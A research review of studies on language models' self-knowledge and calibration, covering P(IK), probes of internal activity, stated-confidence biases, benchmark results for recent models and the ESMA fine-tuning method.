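| Task | AUROC, trivia training only | AUROC, broader training | Brier score, trivia training only | Brier score, broader training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
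| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

On arithmetic, the model trained only on trivia was extremely good at ranking problems by whether it would solve them, but its probabilities didn't match the share it solved, and its Brier score was more than four times as high as after broader training. On LAMBADA it gave low probabilities to almost everything, and broader training largely fixed this. The improvement on GSM8K is the best evidence that P(IK) can generalize, since neither version had trained on those problems.

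P(IK) also responds to information in the prompt. It was 18% for the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and rose to 78% when the prompt included an article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. On maths problems, correct hints raised P(IK) and irrelevant ones lowered it, while wrong hints partly misled the model. These responses are sensible, but they don't show that P(IK) measures what this particular model knows, because an article containing the answer makes a question easier for any reader.

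A high success rate doesn't always show knowledge, either. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking a model for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three times in four.

### Self-knowledge or a sense of difficulty

Kadavath and colleagues recognized that P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is in general. They therefore trained it on two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same design but different pretraining text. They then looked at trivia questions that only one of the models got right.

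| Trivia questions answered correctly by | Mean P(IK) from model A | Mean P(IK) from model B |
|---|---|---|
| A but not B | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| B but not A | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher probabilities to the questions it could answer, so P(IK) contains some information specific to the model. The differences are only about 0.06, though, and each model's average was below 0.5 even on the questions that only it got right.

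The team also trained each model to predict the other's successes. When predicting B's successes, the AUROC was 0.872 starting from B and 0.846 starting from A. When predicting A's successes, it was 0.863 from either starting model. There is therefore some evidence for self-knowledge, but it is weak, and most of what P(IK) measures seems to be common to both models.

Later research with larger models found even less evidence that a model can predict its own successes better than another model can. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B to predict their own and each other's successes on MMLU. Given the answers, Qwen judged both models' answers better than Llama did, probably because it had learned more of the correct ones. Given only the questions, the two predicted either model's success about equally well.

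One of these comparisons is weak evidence about whether a model has special knowledge of itself. Llama predicted its own successes with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's successes with 78.2% accuracy. But Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting success would be about as accurate.

A further experiment gives better evidence that other models can supply much of the information. Xiao, Patil and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to judge Llama 3.1 8B's answers. Qwen's AUROC was 0.857 when it was trained only on Llama's record of right and wrong answers, and 0.890 when it was trained on the combined records of eight models, with the same number of training steps per model. If success depended mostly on facts specific to Llama, other models' records would be unlikely to help.

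*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) points out that such comparisons can hide self-knowledge because models tend to succeed on the same questions. In its tests, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict whether a given model would answer a question correctly, using a model's internal activity on that question. Across all questions, probes using another model's activity usually did as well as probes using the model's own.

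On questions where only one of the two models was right, probes reading the model's own activity had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions, in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but no advantage for maths. The factual advantage grew gradually through the model's layers, which Ashuach and colleagues consider consistent with each model retrieving facts from its own memory.

Choosing these questions probably exaggerates the advantage. A probe reading model B's activity partly learns when B will succeed, and this misleads it about A because B fails on these questions whenever A succeeds. But the choice of questions would be much less likely to favour the model's own activity if neither model's activity held anything specific to that model. The factual result is therefore evidence of a small amount of self-knowledge, although an outside classifier reads it and the model doesn't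 report it.

A model's internal activity can also show why it is uncertain, which a probability alone can't. A probability of 50% on the top word after "Vänern is the largest lake in" means that the model lacks a fact, but the same probability after "Vänern is" may only mean that the sentence could continue in many ways. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, trained probes on small models to predict whether a much larger model would be nearly certain of the next token. The probes had an AUROC above 0.9, and those trained on Wikipedia text had an AUROC above 0.8 on computer code.

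Each probe was trained only on tokens about which the small model was about equally uncertain, so it had to use more than the amount of uncertainty. This is good evidence that the small model's activity differs between cases where it lacks knowledge and cases where several next words would be acceptable. It is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a reader can often tell from a sentence that the next word has to be a particular name or date without knowing which one.

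### When chat models state their confidence

Most people who use chat models see only the text, so the confidence a model states matters more to them than its token probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* found in 2023 that chat models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the probabilities of their answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found in 2026 that tuned models' stated percentages were very poorly calibrated, but the two studies asked the models to do different things.

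The 2023 study asked models open questions, scored calibration only on each model's top answer, and used probabilities estimated by sampling answers as the comparison. The 2026 study had models rate every option, including ones they would never have chosen, and compared tuned models with their base versions.

A model's ECE can differ greatly depending on which answers are rated. Suppose a model is 90% confident in its chosen answers, which are right 80% of the time. Its top-answer ECE is 0.10. If it also gives 60% to each of the other three options, which are each right about 7% of the time, its ECE over all four is 0.43. Its ratings for each question add up to 270%, although only one option can be right.

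Real models made this kind of error. When each option was presented as the model's own answer, its confidence across the options added up to roughly 198% to 315% on average, depending on how the team measured confidence. Good calibration on a chosen answer therefore doesn't show that a model can judge any answer it is given. The 2026 result also doesn't refute the 2023 finding, which was about chosen answers and involved different models.

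Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who seems to have given it. They put the same answer either in the model's turn or in the user's message. The table shows how much higher confidence and ECE were when the answer appeared as the model's own, averaged over six models on MMLU.

| Measure of confidence | Increase in confidence | Increase in ECE |
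|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.158 | 0.098 |
| Stated percentage | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Phrase, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.268 | 0.261 |

GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with confidence 0.08 to 0.22 higher for answers presented as its own. The prompts for stated percentages also differ slightly, with "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other. This may contribute to the difference in confidence, but it is hard to separate from the effect the team wanted to measure.

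Higher confidence in one's own answer can be reasonable, because if a model is right 75% of the time, its choice of an answer is good evidence for that answer. In this experiment, however, each of the four options appeared in the model's turn, so the model had not chosen most of them. A better test uses the model's own answers. On maths problems and a version of MMLU without options, the models were again more confident when their answers appeared in their own turn and, on average, worse calibrated.

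Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend putting a model's answer in the user's message before asking the model how likely the answer is to be right. This reduces overconfidence without retraining. The bias counts against accurate self-report, because the model's confidence changes with whose message contains the answer, even though its knowledge of the subject stays the same.

### How recent models perform

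In Confidence Bench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested models' stated confidence on 200 private four-option questions, 50 from each of four categories: spatial puzzles, precise calculations, words at given places in well-known books, and "unknowable" facts, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question.

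The last column of the table gives a × (1 − a), where a is accuracy. A model can get a Brier score below this value only if its confidence distinguishes, to some degree, between correct and incorrect answers.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Lowest possible without discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
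| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard setting | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The best models were fairly well calibrated, and their Brier scores were too low to be possible without discrimination. The volunteer's score was about the same. But one person is a weak baseline, and the volunteer's reported accuracies in the four categories average 66%, which doesn't match the overall accuracy of 70.5%.

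Some of this discrimination must come from recognizing the kind of question. The calculations were easy for most of the models, while the colour of a distant kiosk is impossible to work out. A model could therefore do well by giving high confidence to calculations and low confidence to questions about kiosks, even if it couldn't tell which calculations it had got wrong.

The unknowable questions also show how much a prompt can influence stated confidence. The strongest models usually gave 25%, which the prompt defined as guessing randomly among the four options, although they were right far more often than that. They may have been applying this definition instead of estimating their chances, and if so, they did not account for their guesses being better than random.

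Newer models can do better in both calibration and discrimination, at least on one narrow task. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that most models it tested in June were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, had average confidence within 0.1 points of its accuracy. It and Claude Fable 5 also had the lowest Brier scores, and the July models' confidence separated right from wrong answers better than that of earlier models.

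*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports less encouraging results for models that answer questions as agents. Models from six developers stated confidence above 80% in 120 of their 167 wrong answers (72%). That share alone doesn't prove miscalibration. A perfectly calibrated model that stated 90% confidence in 1,000 answers and 50% in 20 others would make about 110 mistakes, 100 of them at 90%. The stronger evidence is that the models often stated 90% to 100% confidence but were right much less often than that.

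Open research problems are a harder test, because nobody knows the answers in advance. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed problems that were unclear or already solved, leaving 87. The model's average forecast for these was a 61.7% chance of success, but it settled only nine (10.3%).

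The forecasts still had some value for ranking problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70. Khaitan and colleagues conclude that the forecasts can help decide which problems to try. But with only nine successes, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval for the AUROC of about 0.52 to 0.91, and the true uncertainty is larger because some of the solved problems were closely related. The evidence that the model gave higher forecasts to problems it was more likely to solve is therefore far weaker than the evidence that it was overconfident.

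### Testing and training self-report

Song and colleagues tested self-report more strictly than most. In 21 open models, they compared the probabilities a model gives to two sentences with its answer when asked which one is grammatical. If the model can consult its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model, such as one trained from a different random starting point.

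A model's answers matched another model's probabilities more closely the more similar the two models were, but being the same model gave no extra benefit. Most of the models were accurate whether judged by their answers or their probabilities, so misunderstanding the question can't explain the result. The test concerned language rather than facts, but it shows that a model can answer well without reporting on its own probabilities.

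Models' broader descriptions of themselves have a similar weakness. According to *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), these descriptions are very stable when researchers ask again, but they fit other models about as well as the model that gave them, so consistent self-reports are not necessarily accurate.

Training can make a model's reports about what it knows more informative. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. Their method, ESMA, makes many copies of a model with small random changes to its parameters, scores each copy, and moves the model towards the changes that scored well. A copy earns one point for answering correctly and another if its "yes" or "no" about knowing the answer matches whether it answered correctly.

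They measured discrimination with a score called d′:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of "yes" when right) − Φ⁻¹(share of "yes" when wrong)

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means no discrimination, and Park and colleagues describe a d′ of 1 as moderate. The two shares in the table follow from the rates they report.

| Model | Accuracy | "Yes" when right | "Yes" when wrong | d′ |
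|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, before ESMA | 35.7% | 23% | 15% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, after ESMA | 51.2% | 71% | 31% | 1.02 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.2% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |

Gemini's yes-or-no answers were correct 90.7% of the time, less than the 92.7% it would have scored by always answering "yes". After training, the small Qwen model was slightly better than the three commercial models at distinguishing questions it could answer from those it couldn't, even though it could answer far fewer.

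The improvement carried over to a prompt that ESMA hadn't used, which told the model to write "I don't know" when it didn't know the answer. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen answered when it knew the answer, or declined when it didn't, 78% of the time, up from 60%. Its AUROC, based on the probability of "yes", rose from 0.60 to about 0.75. These results show better discrimination but don't show whether calibration improved.

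Park and colleagues also tested whether the models were only reacting to familiar topics. They fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model on half of a set of questions and answers about fictional events, then applied ESMA using ordinary trivia. On the fictional questions, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65, although they had never asked the model during ESMA whether it knew these facts.

This control does not rule out another kind of familiarity. The model had trained on half of the fictional questions, and it answered about half of the full set correctly. If the two halves were mostly the same questions, the model could succeed by recognizing the ones it had seen, without checking whether it could recall the answers.

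It is also unclear what the training changed inside the model. The largest 10% of the parameter changes produced about three-quarters of the gain in d′, so a fairly small part of the network may be responsible for most of the gain. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can answer questions about its knowledge using separate circuits that represent its abilities, without examining its own activity. Such a circuit might learn, for example, that the model usually knows facts about famous people.

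A reliable circuit of this kind could be as useful as real introspection to a user deciding whether to trust an answer. The difference would matter on questions where the usual signs mislead, such as an obscure fact about a famous person. A direct test would be to train a second model on the first one's record of right and wrong answers and compare the two models' predictions on these questions.
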